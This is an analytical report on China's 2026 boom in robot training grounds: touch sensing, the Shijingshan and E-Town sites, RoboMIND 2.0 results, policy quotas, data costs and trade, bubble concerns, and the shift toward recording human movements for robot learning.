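The camera guides the hand to the egg. Over the last few millimeters, the sensors can detect the shell and correct a small error in the camera's estimate. The fingers then close until each presses with, say, one newton. As the arm starts to lift, the sideways force on each finger rises to 0.29 newtons, half the egg's weight, and the egg comes off the table.

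If the shell is wet and μ is only 0.25, the sideways force stops rising at 0.25 newtons, and the fingers slide upward without lifting the egg. The camera image at the start of the lift would look almost the same in both cases, but the touch readings differ. A policy trained on demonstrations in which the trainer tightened the grip at this point can tighten it too, and a grip of 1.2 newtons would be enough.

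Sensor errors matter at forces this small. The Beijing Innovation Center's 2025 brochure lists the touch sensors on its Tien Kung 2.0 robot as accurate to within 0.5 newtons. A reading of one newton could therefore mean a true force of only 0.5 newtons, too little to lift even the dry egg. The robot could squeeze harder to be safe, but that might break a potato chip, though an egg would probably survive.

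Tofu, another of Dong's examples, also changes shape. The force on an egg jumps as soon as the fingers touch the shell, but tofu gives way, so the force builds slowly. A robot can compare the force with how far its fingers have moved to tell how soft the object is and stop squeezing before damaging it. Zhou describes an exhibition where a robot hand with Tashan's sensors picked up a piece of tofu without breaking or dropping it.

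Wu Hongxiao, an engineer at phase three, gave the Global Times the different example of plugging in and removing a USB connector, in the report on Sputnik. The connector hides the port at the critical moment. If it is half a millimeter off, it hits the frame and stops moving while the resistance rises. The sideways force can show which way to shift it. A robot using only its camera might keep pushing.

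A person still has to show a robot how hard to press. At Tashan's "robot kindergarten" in Shijingshan, robots are supposed to learn this by trial and error. *‘Robot kindergarten’ opens in Beijing* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a small spider-like robot there learned to move forward in about 40 minutes without prior knowledge. Kris De Asis, a researcher at the Openmind Research Institute, points out that this was a narrow task and that learning is much harder for a humanoid, which also has to survive its mistakes.

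### Why one robot's data does not fit another

Dong says that engineers often train different designs separately, which makes it hard to transfer skills between them. Even humanoids of similar size differ. Tien Kung 2.0 is seven centimeters taller and 18 kilograms heavier than Leju's Kuavo, and it has 42 movable joints instead of 40. The same joint angles put the two robots' hands in different places, and their cameras film the table from different heights.

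The rate of commands can differ too. Suppose a recording contains ten commands a second, and each moves the hand forward one centimeter. A robot that carries out 30 commands a second would move its hand at 30 centimeters a second instead of 10. Engineers can fix this by dividing each movement into three smaller ones.

A shared action format, such as Robbyant's 55 slots, ensures that a number for the left elbow always goes to the left elbow, but the robots' arms still differ in length. Retargeting software adjusts for this by matching the position of the hand instead of the joint angles, as it does when a robot copies a trainer.

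Retargeting cannot change the camera images, though, which still show the first robot's arms from that robot's point of view. It also can't supply missing information. A recording from a gripper has one number for how far it was open, which is little help in working out where five fingers should go.

Training one model on many robots can address both problems. A model trained on several kinds of arm putting an apple in a box has to rely on what the demonstrations have in common, such as the position of the hand relative to the apple. Fine-tuning then adapts it to a particular robot. A model called XR-1 goes further and converts human movements from videos and recorded robot movements into one shared set of codes.

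Robots also differ in the number, position and type of their touch sensors. Liu Lishan says Tashan's center works with dexterous hands, grippers and one- or two-armed workstations. If all of them carry Tashan's sensors, the company has the advantage that the readings at least use the same units, although a rounded fingertip and a flat gripper still press on an egg differently.

### RoboMIND 2.0

The best public evidence on both touch and mixed robots comes from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics. *RoboMIND 2.0* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to the center's first dataset. The new dataset contains 310,000 demonstrations with six kinds of two-armed robot, a little over 1,000 hours in total.

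| Robot | Design | Tasks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka | two arms on a workbench | 224 | 383 |
| UR5e | two arms on a workbench | 162 | 149 |
| AgileX | two arms on a wheeled base | 143 | 286 |
| ARX | two arms on a wheeled base | 75 | 109 |
| Tien Kung and Tian Yi | humanoids, the second on wheels | 49 and 46 | about 80 together |

Most of the data therefore comes from industrial-style arms, and only about 8% of the hours come from humanoids. The demonstrations involve 1,139 objects and 129 skills. Almost a third of the demonstrations consist of picking something up and putting it down, and the robot also moves around in 20,000 of them. The team gives the number of tasks as both 739 and 759. The task counts by setting, such as kitchens and laboratories, add up to 739, but the task counts by robot add up to only 699.

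Operators steered the robots with headsets, motion-capture suits or a second set of arms. They recorded some of the wheeled robots moving across a room by pushing the base. Reviewers then checked the recordings for twelve kinds of fault, including jerky motion, a second attempt at a grasp and contact with the wrong object.

#### Did touch help?

Only 12,000 demonstrations, about 4% of the total, include touch, and all of them come from AgileX robots with grippers. Touch data is hard to collect. Mu Yao, an assistant professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told Zhou that repeated attempts to build a touch dataset with several institutions had been heartbreaking. Mu now generates the data in simulation.

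To measure the effect, Hou and colleagues trained two models, XR-1 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, with and without the touch readings:

| Task | π0.5 without touch | π0.5 with touch | XR-1 without touch | XR-1 with touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set out a spoon and bowl | 30% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Wipe a workbench | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Put a test tube in a rack | 30% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Put a plate in a cabinet | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
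| Average | 17.5% | 30% | 32.5% | 50% |

If each model made ten attempts at each task, as in the team's main tests, each difference is only one or two attempts and could be luck on its own. But all eight differences are in the same direction, which would be unlikely if touch made no difference. I think touch helps, though how much is uncertain.

The robots still failed at least half the time, so a lack of touch was not their only problem. The experiment also did not test fragile objects, for which touch should matter most. It is not fully independent evidence for Tashan's approach, because Tashan supplied the sensors and, according to its brochure, helped found the center that ran the tests.

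#### Did mixing robots help?

In the team's largest comparison, eight methods attempted 38 tasks on all six kinds of robot. XR-1 succeeded in 41% of its attempts on average and π0.5 in 28%, while the other six methods managed between 13% and 19%. Hou and colleagues credit XR-1's ability to generalize across robots. (This XR-1 comes from researchers at the center and may not be the Xiaomi model of the same name in the LocoManiLab tests.)

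The comparison doesn't show that mixing was the reason. The models differ in design and earlier training, and others among the eight also learned from many robots. The team also fine-tuned XR-1 and the other vision-language-action models separately on each task. The paper doesn't include a direct test, which would mean training two copies of the same model, one on data from a single kind of robot and the other on the same amount of data from all six.

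The closest thing to it is a set of three tasks in which two robots work together. In a mock supermarket, an AgileX robot puts fruit in a basket held by Tian Yi, which then carries it to the checkout. One model plans the task and sends each robot its next step, and a second model controls the movements. The robots can therefore share a plan even though their bodies need different commands.

The team first trained this system only on demonstrations of the three tasks, and it succeeded in 53% of attempts on average. Pretraining on the whole collection of moving-robot data raised the average to 63%. The second version had more data and more varied data, so it is impossible to separate the effects of quantity and variety.

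Further training with a form of reinforcement learning on existing recordings brought the average to 77%. The average reached 93% when the team added as many failed demonstrations as successful ones, and fell to 83% with twice as many failures as successes. This supports the Shijingshan center's decision to keep recordings of dropped cups, at least for training methods that distinguish failures from successes.

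Simulated demonstrations helped too. On the hardest of four tasks, XR-1's success rate on a real robot rose from 50% to 70% when the team increased the ratio of simulated to real data from 1:1 to 5:1. Generated demonstrations rarely helped in the LocoManiLab experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that the RoboMIND simulations copied the real tasks, objects and instructions exactly. Phase three's combination of simulation and real practice therefore looks sensible, provided Tashan's simulations are equally close to the real thing.

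### The training base in E-Town

The Beijing Innovation Center also runs the city's other large training ground, in the E-Town development zone on the opposite side of Beijing. When Liu visited in March 2026 for *Over 100 Androids Train for Precision Tasks* (2026), the base was less than six months old. Its first phase covers nearly 5,000 square meters, half the area of phase two in Shijingshan. Robots there washed dishes, tightened screws, tucked in a dummy and practiced changing a baby's diaper. Xinhua also photographed one doing a chemistry experiment.

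Xinhua reports "more than 120 mainstream robot models" at the base, but 120 is almost certainly the number of machines. A worker told Liu that the base had over 120 devices, which could produce 400 hours of data a day. That is 3.3 hours per device, close to the estimated 3.2 hours per robot in Shijingshan. The center's own dataset uses only six kinds of robot, so 120 models at one site would be surprising.

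E-Town could record 100,000 hours a year over 250 working days, compared with the 60,000 projected for phase two in Shijingshan. Both figures are capacities, and E-Town has not always reached its own. By March it had delivered nearly 20,000 hours, which would take about 50 days at full capacity.

Poor data quality probably explains some of the gap. Jiang Weilai, who heads the base, says only half of its data had passed inspection three months earlier. Bright lights overexposed the images, and robots bumped into props. After more staff training and stricter procedures, the share rose to 95%, which nearly doubled the usable output with the same number of robots.

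The base aims for a million hours, which would take almost seven more years at 400 hours a day with no days off. Jiang also sees the differences between robots as a barrier to reusing the data. The base is therefore exploring ways to record people without a robot, though Jiang says this needs more testing.

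## How China came to have more than 70 training grounds

The Shijingshan center and the E-Town base are part of a building boom that has reached more than half of China's provinces. The most thorough count comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. In its *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), CAICT counted more than 70 training grounds in operation at the end of June 2026, most of them less than a year old, and another 46 planned or under construction.

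### Why the counts differ

Earlier counts were much lower. The March 2026 figure in the table comes from an industry alliance and appears in *In the embodied intelligence industry, data is becoming the new "oil"*.

| Date | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | at least 30 | data-collection facilities | The Standard |
| End of 2025 | more than 40, of which 24 were running | state-backed centers | El.kz |
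| March 2026 | more than 50 | humanoid data centers | industry alliance |
| End of June 2026 | more than 70 running, 46 to come | government and company sites | CAICT |

In six months, the number of working centers seems to have grown from 24 to more than 70, and the total including unfinished sites from about 40 to about 116. Some of this apparent growth comes from a wider definition. El.kz's figures cover only state-backed centers, whereas CAICT also counts sites that companies built for themselves, such as AgiBot's data factory and one belonging to the retailer JD.com.

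CAICT and the alliance both call their counts incomplete, so the real totals may be higher. Even so, the boom is clear, because if most of the 70 sites were less than a year old, at least 35 must date from after mid-2025.

Most of the sites are near Shanghai, near Beijing or in the manufacturing cities of the Pearl River Delta, but smaller cities have them too. On December 4, 2026, China News Service's *教会机器人干活有多难？* reported from one in Maoming, in southwestern Guangdong. Rent is lower in smaller cities, and there are factories and warehouses nearby to copy. Local governments also hope a training ground will attract robot companies. In Fangchenggang, a port near the Vietnamese border, a city investment company and the robot maker UBTech built one with settings for metalworking and a border crossing.

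### From robot targets to training quotas

National policy first focused on producing the robots. Hou reports that in October 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued guidance calling for mass production of humanoids by 2025 and an advanced international position by 2027. Xinhua counted 14,400 humanoids shipped by Chinese companies in 2025, which arguably met the first target. By then, the bigger problem was finding useful work for the robots.

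Eight government departments later called explicitly for training grounds in a plan for AI in manufacturing, and Emirates247 reports that the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 also calls for them. The five-year plan names embodied AI as one of six future industries. Local governments followed with money and premises. CAICT counts more than 40 local policy documents on the subject between 2024 and June 2026.

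The most specific policy is an action plan issued in June 2026 by the industry ministry and the commission that oversees China's central state-owned companies. Xinhua reports that every provincial region has to identify at least 20 priority settings. According to *Real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*, a more detailed summary, the requirement applies only to ten provinces and cities, including Beijing. Each participating central state-owned company has to choose at least ten settings.

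These settings are real workplaces rather than replicas. A company with a suitable job for a robot opens its site to a robot maker and a model developer, and the three agree on targets and who will own the data. If the robot passes its tests, the province or state company is supposed to install it in similar workplaces.

*人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表*, a planning form published by the Beijing government, gives the example of workers who test battery packs and have to plug in connectors that carry several hundred volts. A robot that takes over this job must position the plug to within half a millimeter, finish in 15 seconds and succeed at least 99% of the time. Leju's published model has about half that success rate on its own tasks, which are mostly easier.

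The example calls for ten robots by November 2026. If all ten regions did the minimum at that scale, they would install 2,000 robots. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) gives a much higher national goal. Xinhua's Chinese report describes the goal more loosely, as the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand. Officials could claim to have reached that capacity with far fewer robots at work. The regions' final reports were due on November 30.

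### A standard for robot data

China also has its first industry standard for the quality of robot data, YD/T 6771-2026. CAICT and more than 40 other organizations drafted it, and it took effect on November 1, 2026, according to *从“采得多”到“用得上”* (2026), a commentary on the technology site DoNews. The standard covers the quality that datasets for embodied AI should have and how to evaluate it. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommendation, so training grounds don't have to follow it unless a customer requires it.

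Each training ground decides for itself whether to keep failed attempts, how to mark unusual ones and when to reject a clumsy movement. One site's 10,000 hours of recordings may include thousands that another site would throw away. In Yicai's *具身智能数据“狂飙”，但还未完全实现模型验证* (2026), robot companies complain that the quality of the data on sale is uneven. One now sends its suppliers its own rules before they start recording.

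A common test would help buyers compare datasets, but robots would still have different hands and sensors. The test would also leave much for other standards to cover. On November 10, the national committee for data standards set up a working group on embodied AI data. Another standard, still in development, would rate the training grounds themselves on a scale of up to five stars.

### Who pays

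Local governments and companies often share the cost, as in phase one in Shijingshan, where the district provided the premises and its partner provided the robots. The published accounts describe phase two as a joint project with Leju but do not include each side's share of the cost. AgiBot and JD.com built their own sites.

A training ground of several thousand square meters costs from tens of millions to more than 100 million yuan to build, according to CAICT. Robots are the largest expense. MERICS's *Embodied AI* gives an average price of 300,000 to 500,000 yuan for a Chinese humanoid, so 100 would cost 30 million to 50 million yuan. Replicas of factories and homes can add millions more.

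The central government also has money for the industry. According to MERICS, a national venture fund and three regional funds will invest 1 trillion yuan over 20 years in robotics and other new technologies. It is unclear how much of this will reach training grounds.

#### What an hour of data is worth

According to DoNews, an hour of data from a real robot costs about 300 to 1,000 yuan, and an hour recorded without one costs 100 to 300 yuan. CAICT, which gives similar figures, calculates that a site that cost 50 million yuan to build and produced 100,000 hours of data a year would need more than three years to earn back the investment, even if it sold all of it.

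The Beijing center might take longer. If its 200 trainers each earn 8,000 yuan a month, the bottom of the range that Dong found for permanent jobs, their wages would come to 19.2 million yuan a year. CAICT puts a typical site's entire running costs at only several million yuan, which is hard to believe for a center with so many trainers.

Eight million records of 36 seconds each come to 80,000 hours of data, so wages alone would cost 240 yuan per hour of data. If the robots cost 30 million to 50 million yuan and last five years, they add 75 to 125 yuan per hour. The center would lose money selling data at 300 yuan an hour, even before paying for rent or repairs. At 1,000 yuan an hour it would be very profitable, as long as it found enough buyers.

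#### What Leju earns

Leju has not published what it earns from the nine training grounds it helped build. Hou says the company uses the data to improve its own robots, records data to order for customers who need a particular skill, and supplies data to AI model companies and data traders. Nationally, the main buyers of such data are large robot and model companies, followed by universities and research institutes.

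Leju's nearly 25 million records a year would amount to about 250,000 hours, again at 36 seconds each. If Leju sold every hour once, it would take in 75 million to 250 million yuan. Its real income from data is probably much lower, because it keeps some for itself and may not find buyers for the rest. But it can sell the same recording more than once. Lightwheel, a Chinese robot-data company, has resold some of its best data more than ten times. However, a customer who pays for a custom dataset may not want a competitor to have it too.

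Sales at the E-Town base suggest that finding buyers is a problem. The base had delivered nearly 20,000 hours by March 2026 and nearly 30,000 by September, or about 10,000 hours in six months. It can now produce 180,000 hours a year. The center's own Tien Kung robots use some of the remaining capacity, but probably not all of it.

In China Newsweek's *超70所“学校”，还教不会端盘子？* (2026), Xia Hualin, the head of the base, describes a demanding customer who toured the country's training grounds, then came back to E-Town and bought more than ten times as much data as the year before. The total suggests that few other customers have done the same, or that this customer's first order was small.

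### Data exchanges and sales abroad

The trade in robot data is new. In January 2026, AgiBot and the Hubei training center completed what DoNews calls the country's first sale of robot data between companies. The sale covered several thousand hours of tasks such as picking up cups and folding clothes. Around the same time, a Shanghai model company bought a robot dataset through the Jiangsu provincial data exchange, a state-approved marketplace where companies list datasets. Exchanges in Beijing and Guiyang have also started to list robot data, and JD.com opened its own marketplace in April.

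Most exchanges handle all kinds of data and are poorly equipped to sell robot data. Buyers want to inspect a sample and check its quality before paying, which few exchanges can arrange. Ownership can also be unclear, since the site's owner, the robot's owner and the person who steered the robot may all have a claim to the recording. A district in Nanjing is still trying to encourage sales by paying sellers 10% of the value of robot datasets they sell through an exchange, up to 5 million yuan per company each year.

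CAICT reports one case of data going abroad. In May 2026, a Tianjin branch of PaXini, a company that makes touch sensors and data gloves, exported a data product under the rules of the city's free-trade zone. The product contained no personal information or data that China classes as "important," which both have stricter export rules. CAICT does not give the buyer or the price.

In September 2026, a company owned by Shijingshan district and the Beijing branch of China Telecom launched a platform for selling robot data across borders. Beijing Youth Daily's *石景山人形机器人数据训练中心全面升级* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in China and says it handles every step from listing a dataset to delivering it abroad. The article mentions no completed sale. The center's trainers could be producing data for foreign robot makers, but there is no public evidence yet that they are.

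### Too many of the same thing?

Some of the sharpest criticism of the boom comes from the industry itself. CAICT's report, to which AgiBot and the Beijing Innovation Center contributed, concludes that training grounds are too similar. More than 60% of them cover at least three industries, and 44% of these have the same combination of factory, home and shop. In the mock homes, robots mostly fold clothes and towels or tidy tables. Very few of them practice the harder and probably more useful task of taking tangled wet laundry out of a washing machine and hanging it up.

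Some repetition between sites is useful, because a policy would learn more from towels folded in 70 different rooms than from the same towel folded 70 times in one. But developers have to be able to combine the recordings, and differences in robots and labels often prevent this. Published data can also be faulty. CAICT cites a check by Alibaba's Qwen team in which 81% of the RoboMIND recordings from one type of arm failed a test of whether the commands matched the robot's movements.

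CAICT's headline output figures are also a poor measure of how much usable data the training grounds produce. It expects those already open to reach a combined output of around ten million hours in 2026. That is roughly the amount it says robots would need for a breakthrough like ChatGPT, and at least ten times the world's current supply of good data. The shortage would be nearly over if all of it were usable, but CAICT warns that much of what the sites can record is still far from ready for training.

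DoNews quotes Yao Maoqing, who ran AgiBot's factory and now heads its data company, as saying that even a million hours of the same task may have little training value. Shi Mingwei, who manages data products at the E-Town base, makes a similar point in Jia's *具身智能训练场 机器人“上课”忙* (2026). Both sell data and want customers to pay for quality, but if large totals were enough, they would have no obvious reason to play them down. Caixin's *具身智能训练面临数据瓶颈* reported on November 24, 2026 that many vision-language-action models still lacked sufficiently varied data.

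#### The bubble argument

Investors put 93.5 billion yuan into Chinese embodied AI companies in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026). The worry is that much of the demand for robots comes from the boom itself. Governments help pay for training grounds, which buy robots to record the data that robot companies need before they can sell robots to anyone else.

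Georg Stieler, an industry analyst, told China Newsweek that 50% to 70% of the humanoids made in 2026 may go to data factories. That looks too high. Most sites have around 100 robots, so 70 sites would hold about 7,000. China shipped 23,000 humanoids in the first half of the year according to The Standard, and more than 40,000 according to Jia. Even if all 116 sites were full of robots made in 2026, they would account for only about half of the lower six-month figure. The estimate could still be right if it includes many small company sites that CAICT missed.

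Other demand also depends heavily on the state. Chan (2026) reports in *China builds 85% of the world's humanoids robots for cheap at scale* that orders for humanoids in 2025 were worth more than 2 billion yuan, and that many came from state-owned companies. Some of those robots were for entertainment.

In November 2025, China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned that an overcrowded humanoid market could lead to overcapacity and squeeze spending on research. It had counted around 150 companies making humanoids. On August 28, 2026, according to a Yicai headline, it again cautioned against blindly following the trend. These warnings were about the robot industry as a whole, but the training grounds depend on the same companies as customers.

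On the day of the second warning, news broke that phase one of the Shijingshan center had suspended operations (Yu, 2026, *具身智能迈向2.0*). RealMan, which had helped run the site, called this a deliberate upgrade and said that useful data had to come from real workplaces and homes. Phase one reopened within weeks, but in about half the space and led by two other companies. These changes look more like the result of a failed business model than a routine renovation, although RealMan's explanation may be partly true.

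Supplying robot data is not necessarily profitable, even when the data is scarce. Eidon AI, an American company that recorded people doing housework, closed in September 2026 after a little over two years. Its founder said that robots still lacked data but that the data might not be valuable enough to support an independent company. Eidon released its 1,274 hours of recordings for free.

#### The case for shared sites

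Supporters argue that shared training grounds prevent waste. Zhang Haiwei, who founded a robot company in Hangzhou, told Xinhua that training data for a single use could previously cost a company tens of millions of yuan. The company can now find everything it needs at the city's shared base. The provincial training ground in Guangdong also introduces robot makers to hospitals, factories and energy companies that might use their products.

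This is a good argument for small companies, which could not afford 100 robots and a mock factory, but it is a weaker reason to have more than 70 sites, because a few large ones could offer the same savings. Bigger companies have also built their own sites despite the shared ones. According to CAICT, almost every innovative company in the field has a data factory, partly because its recording methods are trade secrets.

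The planning agency told Jia in October 2026 that it would coordinate the locations of training grounds nationally and improve the supply of data, models and standards. The June action plan also aims to prevent duplicate construction by using existing workplaces. Both measures came after most of the building was done. CAICT expects some sites to struggle to cover their costs and to survive only by specializing, for example in testing robots or supplying recording tools.

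## From operating robots to recording people, 2026

In 2026 a growing number of Chinese companies recorded movements without robots, by fitting people with cameras and sensors while they did ordinary work. According to DoNews's figures, an hour of this data costs about a third as much as an hour from a real robot.

Robots are also slow. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) counted the movements in 100 hours of human video and 100 hours of robot data. The human video contained about 45,000, or one every 8 seconds. The robot data contained about 8,000, or one every 45 seconds, because robot arms move slowly and stand idle for long stretches. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a paper on a dataset of people at work, cites an experiment with a larger gap, in which people produced 1,400 demonstrations an hour by hand and 135 with a robot.

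Robot data also best suits the robot model it was collected on. Recordings of people are not tied to one model, but they do not fit any model exactly.

### Four ways to record a person

The simplest equipment is a camera on the head. *EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,362 hours of first-person video, some of it recorded with an iPhone on a head strap. Software finds 21 points on each hand in every image and estimates their positions in space. It also has to track the head, because if the wearer's head moves 10 centimeters to the left while a hand rests on the table, the hand seems to move 10 centimeters to the right, and a policy would learn a movement that nobody made. The software corrects for this by expressing all hand positions relative to the camera's position at the start of the movement.

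When an object hides the fingers, the software has to guess where they are. The videos also don't record grip force or motor commands, so engineers use the estimated hand movements in place of the commands.

A motion-capture suit records the movement of the whole body, including the legs and back. Beijing Daily reports that ceiling cameras at the E-Town base track people in suits as they perform difficult movements. A suit works well for recording how someone walks or lifts a box, but the box has to be tracked separately. The robot still has to learn to keep its balance when it copies these movements, as it does when it copies a dance.

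Gloves with sensors can measure the bend of each finger even when no camera can see it. Leju uses gloves to steer robots, but they can also record a person working without one. *China's Baihu Data Hub* (2025), an advertisement by MANUS, describes how the Shanghai innovation center uses the company's gloves to build an open collection of human movements, but it does not show that the data improved a robot. Gloves also change how an object feels to the wearer, and they record nothing beyond the hand.

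In the last method, the collector uses a hand-held robot gripper. The Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), published in 2024, attaches a camera to the gripper. A robot with the same gripper and camera records almost the same images, so this data needs less conversion than video of a bare hand. But the collector can only do what two stiff fingers can do, and might move the gripper to places the robot's arm cannot reach.

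The Standard reports that companies advertise for "Universal Manipulation Interface data collectors" at about 20 yuan an hour. It says the job involves wearing sensors in factories, shops and homes, so employers may use the name for any data collection done without a robot.

Teleoperation still has one advantage over all of these methods. Every successful recording proves that the robot can do the task, whereas a person can easily demonstrate something too fast, heavy or delicate for the robot.

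### The rebuilt phase one

Phase one of the Shijingshan center opened in 2025 with rows of robots at tables. Since reopening in September 2026, the center has also recorded people. Beijing Daily describes staff in motion-capture gear who walk, step around obstacles, and pick up and put down boxes. Engineers load these movements onto robots, which practice them through reinforcement learning before being used in industry.

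The site still has robots, and each still had its own human teacher when Beijing Youth Daily visited. The machine-vision company Luster and Zhongguancun Tongli, which runs a startup incubator, lead the rebuilt site. More than ten robot companies helped build it. Its new name, Shijingshan Embodied Intelligence Training Center, became official at a ceremony on September 21, according to Science and Technology Daily.

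The site also films people from many directions at once. This addresses Goldberg's complaint that software can only roughly reconstruct 3D positions from flat images. Two cameras side by side see the same cup at slightly different places in their images, and the difference gives its distance:

z = fB / d

Here z is the distance to the cup, f is the focal length of the cameras in pixels, B is the gap between them and d is the shift between the two images in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a gap of half a meter and a shift of 250 pixels, the cup is 2 meters away. A one-pixel error in the shift changes the result by only 8 millimeters. Extra cameras reduce the error further and can see the cup when a hand blocks the view from one side.

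Science and Technology Daily calls the result a "4D Gaussian light field." To make one, software represents a scene as a huge number of small, soft-edged blobs, each with its own position, shape, color and transparency. It adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the image from every camera. The fourth dimension is time, so when someone lifts the cup, its blobs move too. The software can then draw the scene from a position where there was no camera, such as the height of a robot's head. Retargeting alone cannot produce these new views, though they still show human arms.

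Shi Guangyao, a regional manager at the technology supplier Yuanke Shijie, told Beijing Daily that recording people produces better data, and more of it per hour, and that the data suits robots of different brands. The claim about speed is believable, given the counts by Ma and colleagues. But the data only partly carries over between brands, because each kind of robot still has to practice the movements with its own body. None of the reports on the reopening gives a success rate, a number of recorded hours or a comparison with the old method.

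### What a world model predicts

Beijing Daily says that a "4D world model" is the foundation of the whole site. In robotics research, a world model is a network that takes an observation and a robot's action and predicts the next observation. It differs from a policy, which chooses the action. If a robot pushes a cup past the edge of a table, a good world model predicts that the cup will fall.

Many recent world models predict video. The one that Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ropedia W0*, trained works like this:

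(I₁, …, I_T) ~ p(I₁, …, I_T | I₀, w, c₁, …, c_T)

I₀ is the current image, w is a written description, and I₁ to I_T are the future images. The values c₁ to c_T describe how the camera and hands will move. The sign ~ means that the model draws one future from a range of possible ones, so the same start can lead to different predictions.

Video of people is useful for this kind of training because a cup falls the same way whether a person or a robot pushes it.

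A robot can use a world model to compare several plans before it moves. Amer, Bankovic and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex 2.0*, describe a system from Sereact, a company that makes software for warehouse robots. In one example it imagines six possible futures, gives each a score and carries out the best one. The score is

S = Δp − λρ + βd

where Δp is the predicted progress toward finishing the task, ρ is the risk of a failure along the way and d is the chance of success. The weights λ and β set how much risk and success count.

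Suppose both weights are 1 and the robot can grasp a glass quickly or slowly. The quick grasp has a progress of 0.5, a risk of 0.3 and a chance of success of 0.6, so it scores 0.8. The slow grasp has a progress of 0.4, a risk of 0.05 and a chance of success of 0.7, so it scores 1.05 and the robot chooses it. This only works if the predictions are accurate. If the model wrongly predicts that a wet glass will not slip, the wrong grasp will get a high score and the robot will choose it.

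The term seems to mean more than this in Shijingshan. Beijing Daily describes the 4D world model as connecting decisions, scene reconstruction and the robot's movements. But a reconstruction only shows what happened in front of the cameras. Predicting what would have happened if the person had pushed the cup harder is a different, harder problem, and the center has not published any predictions that outsiders could check.

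### Do recordings of people improve a robot?

The EgoVerse project tested this on real robots in several laboratories. It used three machines: two pairs of arms with grippers, mounted differently, and a Unitree G1 humanoid with dexterous hands. The tasks were moving objects into a container and tipping them out, placing a cup on a saucer, and packing a grocery bag.

For each task, operators recorded about 150 to 300 demonstrations on the robot. The researchers trained one policy on these demonstrations alone and another on the demonstrations plus first-person recordings of people doing the same task. They planned 20 attempts per task under familiar conditions and 20 with new objects and surroundings, and awarded points for each completed step.

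Adding the human recordings improved the results by up to 30%, in both familiar and new conditions. The only clear exception was on one of the two-armed robots, where the policy became worse at packing the grocery bag. Punamiya and colleagues suspect that this robot's build forced its operators to pack the bag differently from how people do it by hand.

The kind of human data also mattered. Used alone, eight hours of varied recordings from many places did little, as did recordings that closely matched the robot's own tasks and surroundings. But two hours of matched recordings were enough for the policy to benefit from two hours of varied ones, and more varied data improved it further. If this result holds more widely, a training ground is useful even when most of the data comes from elsewhere, because people and robots can do the same job there in the same room.

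#### 5,000 hours of each

Ma and colleagues compared the two kinds of data directly by pretraining one copy of a model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data. They then fine-tuned both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks from AgiBot World, and measured how far the predicted actions were from those in recordings not used in training.

| Pretraining data | Error on the 15 tasks | Error on 25 new tasks |
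|---|---|---|
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

The human video made little difference on familiar tasks but reduced the error on new ones by about 20%, probably because it is more varied. Robot data comes from a limited number of workstations, while the human video shows kitchens, workshops and gardens.

A lower error does not always mean that a robot performs better, as Leju found with its own models. The team tested the model trained on human video on a real AgiBot robot, where it succeeded in 92.5% of attempts with familiar objects and 90% with new ones. But it compared these results only with a model that had no robotics pretraining, which succeeded in 40% and 0% of attempts, respectively. Readers of the paper's summary could easily mistake this for evidence that human video works better than robot data.

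*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) supplied part of the missing comparison in November, though only in simulation. After 5,000 hours of pretraining, the model that learned from human video succeeded in 52.3% of attempts in unfamiliar scenes, compared with 45.6% for the one that learned from robot data. The human-video model did better at every amount of pretraining from 500 hours up.

#### Ropedia W0

Liu and colleagues published their world model, trained on about 10,000 hours of human video and 3,000 hours of robot video, in October 2026. Ropedia, the company behind the project, recorded more than 6,000 hours of the human video. To put the human and robot video in the same format, the team drew a skeleton over each image, following the fingers of a hand or the jaws of a gripper, and recorded the path of the camera. They trained the model first on human video and then on an equal mixture of human and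 robot video.

The model's predictions for robots improved as the team added more human video. To test whether this also helped a robot act, the team used W0 as the starting point for a policy called FastWAM and tried it on a Unitree G1 that had to walk and handle objects. The robot completed an average of 56.7% of the task with this version, compared with 33.3% with the ordinary FastWAM and 50% with a third policy, Ψ₀.

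The figures come from a single task and measure partial progress, not complete successes. The ordinary FastWAM did not receive an equal amount of robot data for comparison, so the result shows the value of W0's training as a whole. In simulation, the gains were smaller and less consistent. With only ten demonstrations per task, overall success under changed conditions rose from 33.6% to 36.7%, but success when the camera moved fell from 18.3% to 10.9%.

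W0 may be more useful for testing policies. It ranked five versions of a policy in the same order as a conventional simulator, and the two sets of scores agreed closely. If that also works for factory tasks, a company like Leju could discard its weaker models before spending dozens of hours on robot trials.

#### Can robots be left out completely?

*HumanEgo* (2026) reaches the most extreme conclusion, that users of its method should not collect any robot data. Its policy succeeded in 65% of attempts when trained on 30 minutes of robot data, 72.5% when human video replaced a quarter of that data, and 95% when human video replaced all of it.

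That conclusion probably does not apply to most systems. *HumanEgo* uses a format designed to look the same whether a person or a robot is moving. HubEgo-100K cites another project, DexWild, in which too much human data in the mixture made the robot perform worse. Ma and colleagues also needed robot demonstrations for the last stage of training. A robot hall like phase two may therefore be best used to record fewer demonstrations, for fine-tuning models that have already learned the basics from people.

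### Ten million hours

The retailer JD.com has by far the largest collection plan. Cao Peng, chair of its technical committee, said on November 4, 2026 that the company aimed to gather more than 10 million hours of human video and more than 1 million hours of robot data within two years, according to Yicai Global's *China’s JD.Com Puts Embodied AI at Core of Strategic Layout* (2026).

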